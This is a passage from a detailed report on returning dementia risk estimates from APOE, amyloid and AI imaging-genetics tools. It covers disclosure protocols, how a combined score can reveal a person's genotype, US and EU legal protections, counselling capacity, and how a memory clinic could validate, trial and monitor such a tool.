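A randomised trial, REVEAL-SCAN, has since tested the same idea with amyloid results. Researchers gave a dementia risk estimate to 315 cognitively unimpaired people aged 65 to 80 who had a close relative with Alzheimer's. Half of them, chosen at random, also learned their amyloid scan result. *The impact of knowledge of β-amyloid PET scan result* (Karlawish, Harkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups' scores on four cognitive tests.

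Among the 84 people with elevated amyloid, those who learned their result scored 0.89 points lower six weeks later than those who did not. The total is the sum of four standardised test scores, so this is a small effect of about 0.2 standard deviations per test. By six months the gap had narrowed to 0.50 points and could have been due to chance. Learning that amyloid was not elevated had no effect.

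The effect was much larger in Black participants with elevated amyloid, at 2.01 points after six weeks and 1.63 after six months. Other participants with elevated amyloid showed no effect. The Black group was small, and the six-week confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.57, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. One possible explanation is that people who expect to do badly on a test become anxious and do worse. No one appears to have run a similar randomised trial with APOE results.

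This matters for tools that use memory scores, such as BrainSee. A person who receives a high estimate might do worse on the next memory test because of it, and the tool would then raise the estimate. Disclosing estimates during a validation study could also make a tool look more accurate than it is, since some people with high estimates might score in the MCI range partly because they knew. This is a good reason to withhold the estimates until the study ends.

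### How far the reassuring results carry over

The evidence on mood is consistent, but it comes from similar groups of people in similar conditions. The table covers the main American-led studies of APOE disclosure.

| | First REVEAL trial | CONNECT4 | AHEAD 3-45 screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who learned their genotype | 111 | 598 | 3,414 |
| People with two e4 copies | 3 | 130 | 337 |
| White participants | 96% | 93% | 87% |
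| Longest follow-up after the result | 1 year | 6 months | 3 days |

The study with the most participants has by far the shortest follow-up. It also left out 699 people who had a scan but did not learn their genotype at the same time, some of whom had chosen not to learn it.

Excluding people with high anxiety or depression scores probably makes the results look better than they would in a clinic. The first REVEAL trial excluded people with the highest scores, and CONNECT4 had similar limits. In that REVEAL trial, people's anxiety and depression before the test strongly predicted their scores afterwards. Anxiety and depression are common among people who worry about their memory, and a memory clinic can't turn away everyone who has them.

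Counselling also matters. Wood and colleagues note that in the third REVEAL trial, telephone disclosure matched face-to-face disclosure when a genetic counsellor gave the result, but not when other clinicians did. According to *Pharmacogenetics or predictive genetics?*, some people have described their APOE result as distressing or even traumatic, particularly when they had no proper counselling. Counselling sessions in CONNECT4 averaged an hour, which few clinics could give every patient.

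The studies provide even less evidence on how reactions vary between ethnic groups. Only 10 of the 598 people in CONNECT4 were Black. In AHEAD 3-45, 103 of the 3,414 people were Black, and Grill and colleagues judged the groups too small to compare. CONNECT4 found that non-White participants learned more from video than from the telephone, but only 20 people in its video group were non-White or had no recorded race. The memory results from REVEAL-SCAN are a reason not to assume that everyone reacts alike.

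A clinic can therefore be fairly confident that a well-prepared volunteer who wants to know their risk will cope, but it should be much less confident about someone who receives a dementia forecast from a scan done for another reason.

### People with two copies of e4

People with two copies of e4 have the most at stake, but early studies included hardly any of them. The first REVEAL trial had three, two of whom had mood scores that prompted a safety interview, though neither blamed the genetic result. Results were better in the later CONNECT4 study. Within a week of learning their result, people with two copies averaged about 10 out of 60 on a test-distress scale, compared with about 4 for people without e4, and their scores fell by about two points over six months.

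There is disagreement about what counsellors should tell people with two copies of APOE4. Fortea and colleagues (2024) proposed that having two copies is a distinct genetic form of Alzheimer's disease rather than just a risk factor. They studied 3,297 brain donors, including 273 with two copies, and about 10,000 living people, including 519 with two copies. Nearly all the donors with two copies had Alzheimer's changes in their brains. By age 65, nearly all the living people with two copies had abnormal amyloid in their spinal fluid, and 75% had a positive amyloid scan. Their symptoms also began at a fairly predictable age, as they do in people with the rare mutations that almost always cause the disease.

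The main objection is that abnormal biology is not the same as dementia, which a large minority of people with two copies of e4 never develop. The age at which symptoms begin can also look predictable because the calculation leaves out people who never have symptoms. Brain banks and research centres attract people who are already ill or have affected relatives, so their data overstate the risk. Most participants were also of European ancestry, and e4 has a stronger effect in this group than in people of African ancestry.

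The AHEAD 3-45 screening data offer a partial check. Of the 337 people with two copies of APOE4, 170 had elevated amyloid, 74 had an intermediate level and 93 (28%) had none that the scan could detect. Those 93 people were 63 on average, so many may develop amyloid later, as Fortea and colleagues would predict. The trial excluded people who already had symptoms, which lowers the share with amyloid, but for much of the trial a blood test selected people likely to have amyloid, which raises it. The figures are consistent with a very high risk of Alzheimer's biology, but not with certainty at any given age.

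The dispute affects how far the evidence on distress applies. AHEAD 3-45 staff told people that someone with two copies may never develop dementia. Nobody knows how the same people would have reacted if staff had told them they had a genetic form of Alzheimer's disease.

### Combined risk scores

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have told people a risk score that an AI model had calculated from their brain scan and genes. The nearest equivalent is *Dementia risk factors and biomarkers in subjective cognitive decline* (Pozzi, Solivani and colleagues, 2026), which describes 42 people who received a p-tau217 result, an APOE genotype and a calculated dementia risk at one visit to a prevention clinic in Monza, Italy. The clinic calculated the risk without AI, by multiplying an average risk for the person's age by the relative risks for factors such as smoking and high blood pressure.

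A week later, the 10 people with high p-tau217 had a median distress score of 11.5 out of 88, compared with 4.5 for the others, and one person wanted psychological support. About 60% felt more motivated to change their lifestyle. Because people received all their results at once, the team could not tell which result caused which reaction.

People's calm reactions may reassure a clinic, but they don't show that its risk estimates are accurate. In the Monza calculation, the multiplier was typically about 3.7, which would turn an average risk of 5% into 18.5%. That is probably too high, because the average already includes people who smoke or have high blood pressure, and the risk factors overlap. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unvalidated and may inflate the estimates.

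Most earlier studies did not give people this kind of number. REVEAL participants learned their risk up to age 85, but according to *Dementia risk communication. A user manual for Brain Health Services*, the protocols that research studies used to disclose biomarkers did not tell people their exact risk over a stated period. *Returning pTau-217 results* (Erickson, Harkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an ongoing trial of how to return p-tau217 results, which has not reported findings.

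People could react differently to an AI-generated score than to a genotype. They hear their genotype once and can adjust to it, whereas a score based on scans could rise at every visit. A single percentage also doesn't show whether it came from the scan or the genes, and AHEAD 3-45 suggests that people treat the two differently. If the score is wrong, the patient and doctor may both be unable to see why.

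Researchers could study these questions before a five-year validation study ends, but only if the estimates are already well calibrated, because it would be wrong to mislead participants. They could randomly assign people to receive either the AI estimate or one based on age, a memory test and p-tau217, then compare distress, understanding and later decisions for at least a year. The trial would need to include people with low mood, people without a family history of dementia and enough Black participants to test the memory effect again.

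## Telling a person the result

Clinics that offer healthy people a risk estimate need an agreed way to tell them the result, and no current guideline provides one. The existing blood-test guideline does not cover healthy people, and the Alzheimer's Association's *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Evidence* page lists a guideline on dementia prevention as still in preparation. The best examples to follow are the procedures researchers developed for telling people their APOE and amyloid results.

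### The procedure in order

1. Educate the person before the test. The clinic sends a brochure or video before the appointment. In the REVEAL trials, *Associations between self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information* explains, this material covered the average person's risk, what APOE adds to it, what the assessment would contain and the chance that insurers might ask for the result. Staff should also ask what the person already believes. In *Feasibility and acceptability of remote APOE-genotyping among research volunteers*, Dutch volunteers typically put their own lifetime risk at 50%, though only about 15% of the general population develop dementia by 85. A family history is part of this step, because someone whose relatives became ill unusually young may need a test for the rare single-gene dementias instead.
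2. Get consent for each thing the person could learn. The form should list the risk estimate, the APOE genotype, any amyloid result and unexpected findings on the scan, such as a tumour. In AHEAD 3-45, Grill and colleagues report, everyone who had a scan learned their amyloid result, but the genotype was optional and had its own education and consent. The form should also mention heart disease, because e4 raises cholesterol and the risk of coronary disease. Uhlmann and colleagues want counsellors to discuss both diseases whatever the reason for the test.
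3. Check mood and readiness. The drug trial behind CONNECT4 accepted people who scored at least 24 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination and no more than 6 out of 15 on a depression scale. Investigators could admit people with depression scores of 7 to 10 if they judged it safe. A clinic can use the same limits to decide who needs more support first. It should also ask why the person wants the result, as the manual in *Development of a process to disclose amyloid imaging results* suggests.
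4. Give the result. The counsellor confirms that the person still wants it, states the absolute risk, the period it covers and its uncertainty, then asks the person to explain it back. Six of the 604 people whom Wood and colleagues randomised decided in the end not to learn their genotype. About a quarter of those who went ahead brought a relative or friend, which is especially useful for someone with a poor memory.
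5. Follow up. CONNECT4 staff contacted people after two to seven days, six weeks and six months. A clinic could keep the same schedule and use the first call to check for distress and misunderstanding. The person should receive a written copy of the result and advice to report any new memory problem, even after a low estimate.
6. Discuss relatives. Before the test, the counsellor asks whom the person plans to tell and whether those relatives want to know. Afterwards the person can pass on a letter. The clinic should not contact relatives itself unless the person asks it to.

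The published protocols agree on most of this but differ in how much counselling comes before the result. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* describes the two REVEAL versions in the table.

| Protocol | Before the result | Giving the result |
|---|---|---|
| First REVEAL trial | Two sessions in person | Genetic counsellor, in person |
| Shortened REVEAL protocol | Mailed brochure, then questions at the blood draw | Genetic counsellor or study doctor |
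| Greek trial | Mailed brochure, then a 30-minute session | Second appointment, by video or in person |
| CONNECT4 | Video or brochure | One session of about an hour, by telephone or video |

A single session suits people who have already decided to be tested, as most trial volunteers have. Someone who hears about the tool at a clinic visit for poor sleep would need time to think, so two appointments are the safer default.

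Professional guidance differs more, because experts disagree about whether to test healthy people. The main American guideline, from 2011, recommends against clinical APOE testing. *What do European clinical guidelines say about genetic testing* reports that three European guidelines also advise against routine testing. Uhlmann and colleagues want doctors to offer the test to healthy people with a family history, but say that wider access should wait for new guidance.

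### When a score reveals the genotype

Under protocols such as AHEAD 3-45's, staff give the amyloid result and the genotype separately, so they can respect a person's refusal to learn one of them. A combined model merges its inputs into one number, and it may be possible to infer the genotype from that number.

Suppose Ruth and Helen are non-identical twins aged 68 with the same memory score and the same MRI measurements. Ruth has no copy of e4 and Helen has one. Both want an estimate of their five-year risk of MCI or dementia, but neither wants to know her genotype. The tool puts Ruth's risk at 3%.

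To estimate Helen's, the tool needs to know how much e4 adds when everything else is equal. Jack, Therneau and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term associations between amyloid positron emission tomography, sex, apolipoprotein E*, followed 4,984 people without dementia and found that women with e4 developed it at 2.24 times the rate of women without e4 who had similar amyloid levels. If the same ratio holds for MCI and dementia together, Helen's risk is:

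1 − (1 − 0.03)^2.24 = 0.066, or about 7%

When the twins compare results, only their genes can explain the gap. If APOE is the tool's only genetic input, Helen now knows that she has e4 and Ruth can be almost sure that she does not. The gap would be harder to notice in brothers, because the ratio for men was only 1.37, which would raise 3% to 4%.

Helen wouldn't need a twin to find out that she carries e4. Her doctor could run the tool again with the genotype set to "no e4" and see the estimate fall to 3%. Many doctors would want a report to list the inputs that raised her risk, and that list would include APOE. If an estimate is purely genetic, the number alone is a clue to the genotype. *Interest in genetic susceptibility testing and disclosure of AD dementia risk*, a survey of 442 Dutch adults, used risks of 10%, 30% and 50% by age 85 to represent different APOE genotypes.

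### Three ways to protect someone who does not want to know

To compare the remedies, imagine 1,000 women aged 68, of whom 250 have e4. Their scans and memory scores divide them into three risk groups. Without e4, the five-year risk would be 1.5% for 500 of the women, 3% for 300 and 6% for 200. Having e4 multiplies the rate by 2.24 in every group.

The clinic could report a broad category, such as "lower" for risks under 5% and "higher" for the rest. The higher group would contain 275 women, 125 of them with e4. A woman told only that she was in this group would know that her chance of having e4 was about 45%, up from 25% before the test. The result would be less precise, because women with a 6% risk and women with a 13% risk would get the same message.

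A category does not hide Helen's genotype, though. Her scan and memory score alone would put her in the lower group with Ruth, but e4 moves her into the higher one, so anyone who knows her other results can work out that she carries it. The category hides the genotype reliably only if the clinic also withholds the scan measurements, which many patients will want to see.

Developers could also remedy this by leaving APOE out of the model. Both twins would then receive an estimate of about 4%, which is right on average for women with their scans but too high for Ruth and much too low for Helen. Across the 1,000 women, the AUC would fall from 0.69 to 0.65. The drop would probably be smaller in a tool that included p-tau217, since APOE added very little to memory tests and p-tau217 in the Swedish clinics. Developers who use a polygenic score would also have to remove the variants near APOE, because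 people tend to inherit them along with it.

The clinic could instead give the combined score only to people who agree to learn their genotype. This keeps the full accuracy, but anyone who does not want to know their genotype would have to learn it anyway or go without the estimate. Judging by the number in AHEAD 3-45 who did not learn their genotype with their scan result, this might affect up to a sixth of similar volunteers.

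| Remedy | What Helen receives | Cost in accuracy | Cost in choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad category | "Higher risk" | Risks of 6% and 13% look the same | She may have to forgo her scan measurements |
| No APOE in the model | About 4% | Her risk is understated by about 40% | None |
| Consent to both | About 7%, and her genotype | None | She cannot have the score without the genotype |

The best option is probably to offer two versions of the model. People who accept the genotype get the full version, and people who refuse it get one that never receives their APOE data. The manufacturer would have to validate both, and the report should identify which version produced the estimate.

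In the second case, the clinic should not order the genotype. *Evaluation of Self‐Mediated Alternatives for Risk Testing Education and Return of Results* points out that the 21st Century Cures Act requires American providers to release most test results to patients immediately. A genotype ordered only for the software could therefore appear in Helen's online record before anyone has discussed it with her.

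### A sample result

Suppose Helen changes her mind and agrees to learn both. Her written result might read:

> Among 100 women of your age whose brain scans, memory scores and APOE genes are like yours, we expect about 7 to develop mild cognitive impairment or dementia in the next five years, and about 93 not to. The true number could be anywhere from 4 to 11. Among 100 women of your age in general, we would expect about 4. You have one copy of APOE e4, as about one person in four does. It raises your risk, but many people who have it never develop dementia. This estimate covers only the next five years, and your risk will rise as you get older. We cannot tell from it whether you will be one of the 7, whether Alzheimer's disease has already begun in your brain, or what kind of dementia you might develop. Doctors do not yet have an approved treatment for people without symptoms. If you or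 your family notice a change in your memory or thinking, we recommend seeing your doctor, whatever this result is.

The numbers are invented. Every frequency is out of 100 women so that Helen can compare them easily, and she sees the number who stay well and the number who do not side by side. She also gets the figure for women in general, because "7 in 100" means little without it. Earlier disclosure protocols have no tested wording for explaining a risk over a stated period.

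The range is the hardest part to get right. A manufacturer could calculate a confidence interval from its validation study, but the choice of study can matter more than the number of participants. *APOE-related risk of mild cognitive impairment and dementia for prevention trials* reports that people aged 65 to 69 with two copies of e4 had a five-year risk of MCI or dementia of about 9 to 10% in cohorts drawn from the general population and 35% among volunteers at American Alzheimer's centres. A tool calibrated on the volunteers could overstate an ordinary patient's risk more than threefold, and its confidence interval would not reflect this error.

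Helen will probably also ask about her lifetime risk, and the published figures for one copy differ. *Biomarker‐Based Diagnosis and Care Pathways for Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2026 consensus statement by Belgian experts, gives 25 to 35% for dementia alone by 85, which is higher than Uhlmann and colleagues' 20 to 25% for MCI and dementia together. A clinic should choose one source for all its staff to use and tell patients that others differ.

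### What the result means for children and siblings

Helen passes one of her two copies of the APOE gene to each child, so each has a 50% chance of inheriting her e4. Uhlmann and colleagues give the chances for close relatives:

| Person tested has | Each child's chance of having e4 | Each sibling's chance of having e4 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of e4 | 50% | 50% |
| Two copies of e4 | 100% | 75% |

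The chances rise if the other parent also has e4. If both parents have one copy, a child has a 25% chance of inheriting two copies and a 50% chance of inheriting one.

Only the genetic part of Helen's result is relevant to her family. Her estimate of 7% depends on her age and her scan, so it doesn't apply to her 42-year-old son. A letter to relatives should include her genotype, the chance of inheriting it and where to get counselling. It should leave out her score, which they could mistake for their own risk. Inheriting e4 would not make dementia inevitable for her son, and not inheriting it would lower his risk but not remove it.

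Relatives may also prefer not to know. Ruth had refused to learn her genotype, but she learns from Helen's news that she has at least a 50% chance of carrying e4, even before she considers what the twins' scores reveal. A clinic can't stop Helen from telling her, but the counsellor can discuss this with Helen before she is tested.

APOE testing before anti-amyloid treatment already puts families in this position. *Pharmacogenetics or predictive genetics?* stresses that a test ordered to check the safety of a drug also reveals a risk that relatives may share. Of 100 patients with Alzheimer's, about 60 have e4, and about 15 of those 60 have two copies. If every patient had two children, the 60 carriers would have 120 children, and at least 75 of them would be expected to have e4, though none had asked for a test. In the United States, healthy relatives who want to be tested often cannot get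 a clinical test, so some buy one online without counselling.

### Insurance and employment in the United States

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or decide who gets cover. It also bars employers with 15 or more staff from using it in hiring, firing or promotion decisions. The Act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor quoted in Being Patient's *Alzheimer’s Biomarker Tests Could Screw Up Your Insurance*, considers the gaps in disability and long-term care insurance the most serious for people worried about Alzheimer's.

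Some states go further and protect genetic information in decisions about life, disability or long-term care cover, according to the Jackson Laboratory, a genetics research institute. Florida, for example, has barred life and long-term care insurers from using genetic test results since 2020. A counsellor therefore has to know the law where the patient lives, and should raise insurance before the test, while the patient can still truthfully say they have not been tested.

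Whether GINA covers a risk score depends on how the tool produced it. The Act defines a genetic test as an analysis of DNA, RNA, chromosomes, proteins or metabolites that detects genotypes, mutations or chromosomal changes. It also covers family history and relatives' genetic test results.

| Result | Genetic information under GINA? |
|---|---|
| APOE genotype | Yes |
| Combined score that uses APOE | Probably, because it rests on a genetic test and can reveal the genotype |
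| Score from an MRI scan and memory tests | No |
| Amyloid PET scan or p-tau217 blood test | Probably not, because neither detects a genotype |

The second row is an interpretation, and a court could decide that GINA protects only the genetic part of the score. In the third row, leaving APOE out of the model respects a person's wish not to know their genotype, but the resulting score loses GINA's protection.

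The limits of genetic discrimination law hardly matter for health insurance, because the Affordable Care Act stops insurers from refusing people or charging them more for existing conditions. But a long-term care insurer could ask about a high scan-based score in a state whose law covers only genetic tests. The label a doctor records also matters, because GINA does not protect people from discrimination based on a disease they already have. A healthy applicant whose doctor had recorded a positive amyloid scan as "Alzheimer's disease" would find it harder to answer an insurer's questions than one whose doctor had written "raised risk".

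### Article 4 of the IVDR and national rules in Europe

European law covers counselling in more detail. Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the IVDR, requires member states to ensure that, when health services use a genetic test for diagnosis, treatment, prediction or prenatal testing, the person receives relevant information on the test's nature, significance and implications. If the test shows a predisposition to a disease generally considered untreatable, member states must also ensure appropriate access to counselling.

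The duties apply to the use of the genetic test, so they should cover a patient whose APOE result is entered into an imaging-genetics tool, even if the medical devices regulation governs the software. The tool's maker does not have to provide the counselling, but a hospital would need to know who will provide it.

A government's duty to guarantee counselling about dementia risk depends on the disease being "untreatable". The duty probably still applies to healthy people, because the approved drugs are only for people with symptoms. If one of the prevention trials succeeds, a government could argue that the disease is treatable and that it no longer has to guarantee counselling, just as many more people start asking for tests.

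Article 4 also makes an exception for companion diagnostics, the tests doctors use to decide whether a particular drug suits a patient. An APOE test before anti-amyloid treatment would probably count as one. The patient would still be entitled to information, but the state would not have to ensure access to counselling, even though the result matters to the patient's children as much as any other APOE result.

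The European Union set only limited rules on counselling, reasoning that national differences would have little effect on trade between countries. Article 4 lets member states adopt stricter rules, and some have. France and Germany have effectively banned genetic tests sold directly to consumers, and German law requires doctors to provide counselling before a predictive test unless the person declines it in writing. European countries also differ on whether insurers may use genetic results, so a manufacturer cannot write one consent form for the whole EU.

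### Who will do the counselling

The United States has several thousand certified genetic counsellors, most of whom work in fields other than dementia, such as cancer and pregnancy. A counsellor who held four one-hour sessions a day for 220 days a year would see 880 people. At that rate, seeing 500,000 people a year, roughly the number of Americans who develop dementia annually, would take about 570 full-time counsellors. Seeing healthy relatives, and people without a family history who wanted a risk estimate, would take more.

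Under the 2011 American guideline, APOE testing should take place only with genetic counselling. Klee, Dratch and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Patient Resource for Lecanemab APOE Genetic Testing*, think it is unfeasible for counsellors to see every patient considering anti-amyloid treatment. Many clinics have little experience of disclosing results, since only 7% of Alzheimer's research centres in a 2019 survey said they told participants their genotype. Some countries also lack professional standards. Greece does not regulate genetic counsellors, and biologists ran the sessions in the trial by Makri and colleagues.

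One solution is to share counsellors between clinics. In CONNECT4, ten counsellors at the University of Pennsylvania served 20 sites in 13 states by telephone and video, using licences that covered several states. Insurers reimburse counselling poorly, so such a service is hard to sustain outside a research grant. The REVEAL telephone results are also a reason to train other staff before giving them this work.

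Digital tools could reach more people. The eSMARTER trial is enrolling about 600 adults aged 60 to 80 and randomly assigning them to learn their APOE genotype either from a health professional by telehealth or on their own through a website or chatbot. Participants can also choose to learn their p-tau217 result. The trial tests whether digital disclosure is no worse than disclosure by a professional. Even if it is no worse, the trial will not show whether people can understand a combined score delivered digitally, since a genotype is much easier to explain than a number that mixes genes, age and a scan.

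For now, clinics could use videos and written material for the education everyone needs and keep counsellors' time for the harder conversations. Uhlmann and colleagues recommend a genetic counsellor when the family history suggests a single-gene dementia. People who have two copies of e4, have low mood or may already have MCI should also see one if possible.

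## Putting the tool into a memory clinic and monitoring it

Besides preparing consent forms and counsellors, a clinic has to check whether a tool's results are accurate for its own patients. Suppose a regulator has authorised an imaging-genetics tool that estimates the five-year risk of Alzheimer's dementia in people with MCI and flags those at high risk. No such tool is on sale yet, but most of the same steps would apply to BrainSee.

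### From purchase to routine use

1. Compare the clinic's patients with the label. Staff count how many of last year's patients the label covers, by diagnosis, age, ancestry, other illnesses and scanner. In *Plasma p-tau217 measured by the Elecsys automated immunoassay*, 70% of patients at specialist clinics were at the MCI stage, but a clinic that mostly sees dementia would have few eligible patients. Scans from elsewhere are another obstacle. Persson, Rhodius‐Meester and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic MRI Volumetry Assisted Visual Assessment of the Medial Temporal Lobe*, report that about a third of patients at an Oslo memory clinic had no recent MRI scan on arrival. The rest already had one, often from another hospital's machine, which the label may not cover.
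2. Run the tool on past patients. Staff retrieve the scans of people who had MCI at least five years ago and compare the estimates with what happened to them. If 30% developed Alzheimer's dementia, 350 patients would supply about 105 cases, enough to measure sensitivity to within about eight percentage points. The genetic half is harder to test because clinics usually keep scans but not DNA. Asking past patients for a sample now would leave out those who have died, so a clinic may need a partner hospital with stored samples.
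3. Run the tool silently on current patients. For three to six months, with the patients' consent to genotyping, the software processes every eligible case and nobody treating them sees the output. Staff record rejected scans, delays, the share flagged and agreement with p-tau217. A Barcelona memory clinic checked its blood test in a similar way in *Prospective evaluation of plasma pTau217 stability for the detection of Alzheimer’s disease*. It tested samples from 280 consecutive patients, compared storage conditions and reagent batches, and checked its old cut-offs against spinal fluid in 109 of them.
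4. Compare the tool with something simpler. In *Performance of Plasma Phosphorylated tau-217 in Patients on the Continuum of Alzheimer’s*, the blood test alone predicted which of 81 people with MCI would progress to Alzheimer's, with an AUC of 0.876 over an average of 56 months. The clinic should decide before the silent run how much better the tool has to be, and return it if it falls short.
5. Agree who sees the output and what it triggers. The specialist could receive it after recording a provisional diagnosis. A flag would lead to a p-tau217 test and a counselling appointment. Without a flag, the usual investigation would continue, with another memory test a year later. Nobody should cancel a test or discharge a patient because of a low estimate.
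6. Train the staff. The doctors who made errors with BrainSee misunderstood its output or whom it was for, so training should cover both, using real cases from the silent run, including some that the tool got wrong.
7. Go live with a few doctors, review every case with them after three months, then extend the tool to the whole clinic and review it every year.

### Whether doctors make better decisions

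A silent run can show that the estimates are accurate, but not that doctors use them well. Persson and colleagues tested how doctors use NeuroQuant, commercial software that measures the hippocampus and compares it with those of healthy people of the same age and sex. Two neuroradiologists rated brain shrinkage on 366 patients' scans. For each patient, one radiologist had the software's report and the other did not. The table gives the AUC for two tasks.

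| | Dementia or subjective decline | Alzheimer's or another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Radiologist with the software's report | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Software alone | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The software's report did not significantly improve the radiologists' ratings overall, but it did help in patients over 65. The software did better alone than with a radiologist. Persson and colleagues suggest that the radiologists gave its results little weight because they had long experience rating scans by eye and less experience with the software. A manufacturer that reports only its software's accuracy may therefore overstate what a clinic will gain. The study was retrospective and the hospital upgraded its scanner twice during the study period, so it doesn't show how the software would affect care.

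There is more prospective evidence for blood tests. Burnham, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the Lilly SP‐X p‐tau217 plasma assay on management of patients*, randomly assigned 538 people with cognitive impairment at 28 US sites to have the test (352) or not (186). Doctors changed their planned management for 85.8% of tested patients. When the result contradicted the working diagnosis, they changed the diagnosis in 70.5% of cases, compared with 15.6% of untested patients.

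These figures show that doctors believed the test, which is necessary for patients to benefit but does not prove that they did. Burnham and colleagues, who work for the test's maker, Lilly, do not report how often plans changed in the untested group, and they were still collecting data on the care patients actually received over six months. Other studies also stop short of showing a benefit to patients. In Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), *Clinical Utility of Plasma p‐tau217 Compared to PET and CSF*, adding the blood test led to revised diagnoses in a group of 622 memory-clinic patients. In *Disclosure of plasma p‐tau217 measure improves diagnostic confidence*, two neurologists rated their confidence in anonymised cases before and after seeing the result.

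The UK's ADAPT trial plans to enrol 1,100 people aged 50 or over at their first visit to an NHS memory clinic, all with measurable impairment, according to its entry in the trial registry ISRCTN (2025). Everyone gives blood at the start, and doctors receive the p-tau217 result at three months for half of them and at 12 months for the others. The main outcome is the share diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease at three months. More diagnoses help patients only if they are correct and lead to better care, so the trial's data on treatment, quality of life and costs over 15 months will be more informative. The trial is due to end in March 2029. A second British project, READ-OUT, plans a randomised trial of whether giving patients and doctors blood results improves care, according to Veeva's *Real world dementia outcomes observational study*.

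### A randomised trial of the tool

A trial of the imaging-genetics tool could copy ADAPT's design with a stricter comparison. All participants would have MCI, and all would receive a p-tau217 test and the same advice about planning for the future. The software would calculate an estimate for everyone, and random assignment would decide whether the patient and doctor received it immediately or a year later.

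The main outcome could be the share of people who, within 12 months, had legally appointed someone to make decisions for them. This matters to patients and can change within a year. If the estimate raised the share from 30% to 40%, the trial would need about 710 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 900 if a fifth dropped out. The team would also compare distress, quality of life, treatment side effects and costs.

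Recruitment might take two years, so the main result would come after about three. The team could then follow participants through their medical records until five years after enrolment, to see how many developed dementia and how many moved into care homes. However, doctors may start treating the comparison group differently after seeing many estimates. Assigning whole clinics at random would prevent this but would need more patients.

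### What 1,000 assessments would involve

Suppose the clinic uses the tool on 1,000 people with MCI in a year, under these assumptions:

- Three in ten will develop Alzheimer's dementia within five years, a lower share than in most research cohorts.
- The tool has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%. In a worse case, these fall to 65% and 80%.
- Everyone flagged has a p-tau217 blood test with two cut-offs. People between the cut-offs need PET or a lumbar puncture. In *Alzheimer's disease diagnosis and plasma phospho-tau217 (ADAPT) study stage 1*, this applied to 19.4% of people in the group checked against spinal fluid and 34.2% in the group checked against PET.
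- APOE e4 is present in 60% of the future Alzheimer's patients and 25% of the others.
- A counsellor spends an hour with everyone who is flagged or has e4.

| Out of 1,000 people | Expected accuracy | Worse accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 295 | 335 |
| Flagged, but will not develop Alzheimer's dementia within five years | 70 (24%) | 140 (42%) |
| Not flagged, but will develop it | 75 | 105 |
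| Blood tests | 295 | 335 |
| PET scans or lumbar punctures | 57–101 | 65–115 |
| Hours of counselling | about 500 | about 540 |

A counsellor who holds four one-hour sessions a day, or 880 a year, would spend more than half of them on the counselling alone. The range for PET scans and lumbar punctures is plausible, since *Plasma p‐tau217 for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis* reports that using two cut-offs could have avoided 65% of lumbar punctures in 163 patients, leaving 35%.

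The blood tests would not remove all the false alarms, because many people with amnestic MCI and amyloid stay stable for at least five years. Some of the 70 people would therefore receive a high estimate and a positive blood test but not develop dementia in that time.

The tool could save money on tests. The Independent reports that in Britain a PET scan or lumbar puncture costs about £1,500 and the blood test £100. At those prices, confirmatory tests for the 295 flagged people would cost £115,000 to £181,000. Giving all 1,000 people the blood test first, with the same follow-up, would cost £391,000 to £613,000. The difference, about £280 to £430 per person assessed, would have to cover the software, genotyping, counselling and any extra scans. The saving disappears in a clinic that offers anti-amyloid drugs, because everyone with MCI who might be treated needs an amyloid result, whether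 or not the tool flags them.

### Monitoring before the outcomes arrive

If the clinic went live in January 2027, it could not fully check its first estimates until 2032. By then, about 5,000 people would have received one. BrainSee's postmarket study faces the same delay. In the meantime, the clinic would have to rely on indirect signals.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
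| Shifts in inputs, such as age, scan quality, hippocampal volume or the share with e4 | A new scanner, a laboratory error or a change in referrals | A change in how well the same inputs predict dementia |
| Share of people flagged | A sudden software fault or a large change in patients | Extra false alarms that offset missed cases |
| Agreement with p-tau217 or PET | Flags in people without Alzheimer's pathology | Wrong forecasts in people who do have it |
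| Dementia within one or two years | Missed cases who decline fast | Errors in people who decline slowly |

A tool could agree with p-tau217 almost perfectly and still predict decline badly, because the blood test detects the disease's biology, not dementia itself. Hazan (2025) stresses this distinction in *Cut points and gray zones*. Agreement is also misleading if only flagged people have the test, because the clinic never learns whom the tool missed. Testing 100 randomly chosen unflagged people each year, with their consent, would fill that gap.

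If flagged people start lecanemab or donanemab and decline more slowly, the tool will appear to overestimate risk even if its original forecasts were right. The clinic should record who receives treatment and analyse their outcomes separately.

A single clinic also has small numbers. With 250 assessments a quarter, it would expect about 74 flags, and chance alone would rarely take the count outside 53 to 95. In the worse case in the capacity table, where false alarms double, the count would rise only to about 84, so this check would miss the problem. Tracking dementia among unflagged people would also reveal a problem slowly. If cases occurred at an even pace, the clinic would expect about 15 in the first year after assessment, and the worse case would produce about 21, which could easily be chance. Over five years, the totals would be 75 and 105, a much clearer difference. Clinics that pool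 their results would find such a problem sooner.

### When to suspend the tool

The clinic should write its rule for suspension before going live and name one person who can apply it without asking a committee. Using the same example, staff would stop showing estimates immediately if:

- the software gives a patient someone else's result, or an estimate from a scan it should have rejected;
- after an update or a scanner change, estimates for a stored set of test cases move by more than two percentage points in more than 5% of cases;
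- the manufacturer or a regulator warns of a fault that could affect the clinic's patients.

They would also stop if they could not explain one of these results within ten working days:

- fewer than 53 or more than 95 flags in a quarter;
- more than 26 unflagged people from one year's group developing dementia within 12 months;
- a positive p-tau217 rate among the 100 randomly chosen unflagged people that is 15 points higher than in the silent run.

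The last three limits allow for chance variation, so they would catch only large failures. Stricter limits would catch smaller ones but would also interrupt the use of a sound tool more often. The stored test cases matter even for updates the FDA has approved in advance under a change control plan, because the manufacturer will not have tested those updates on the clinic's scanners.

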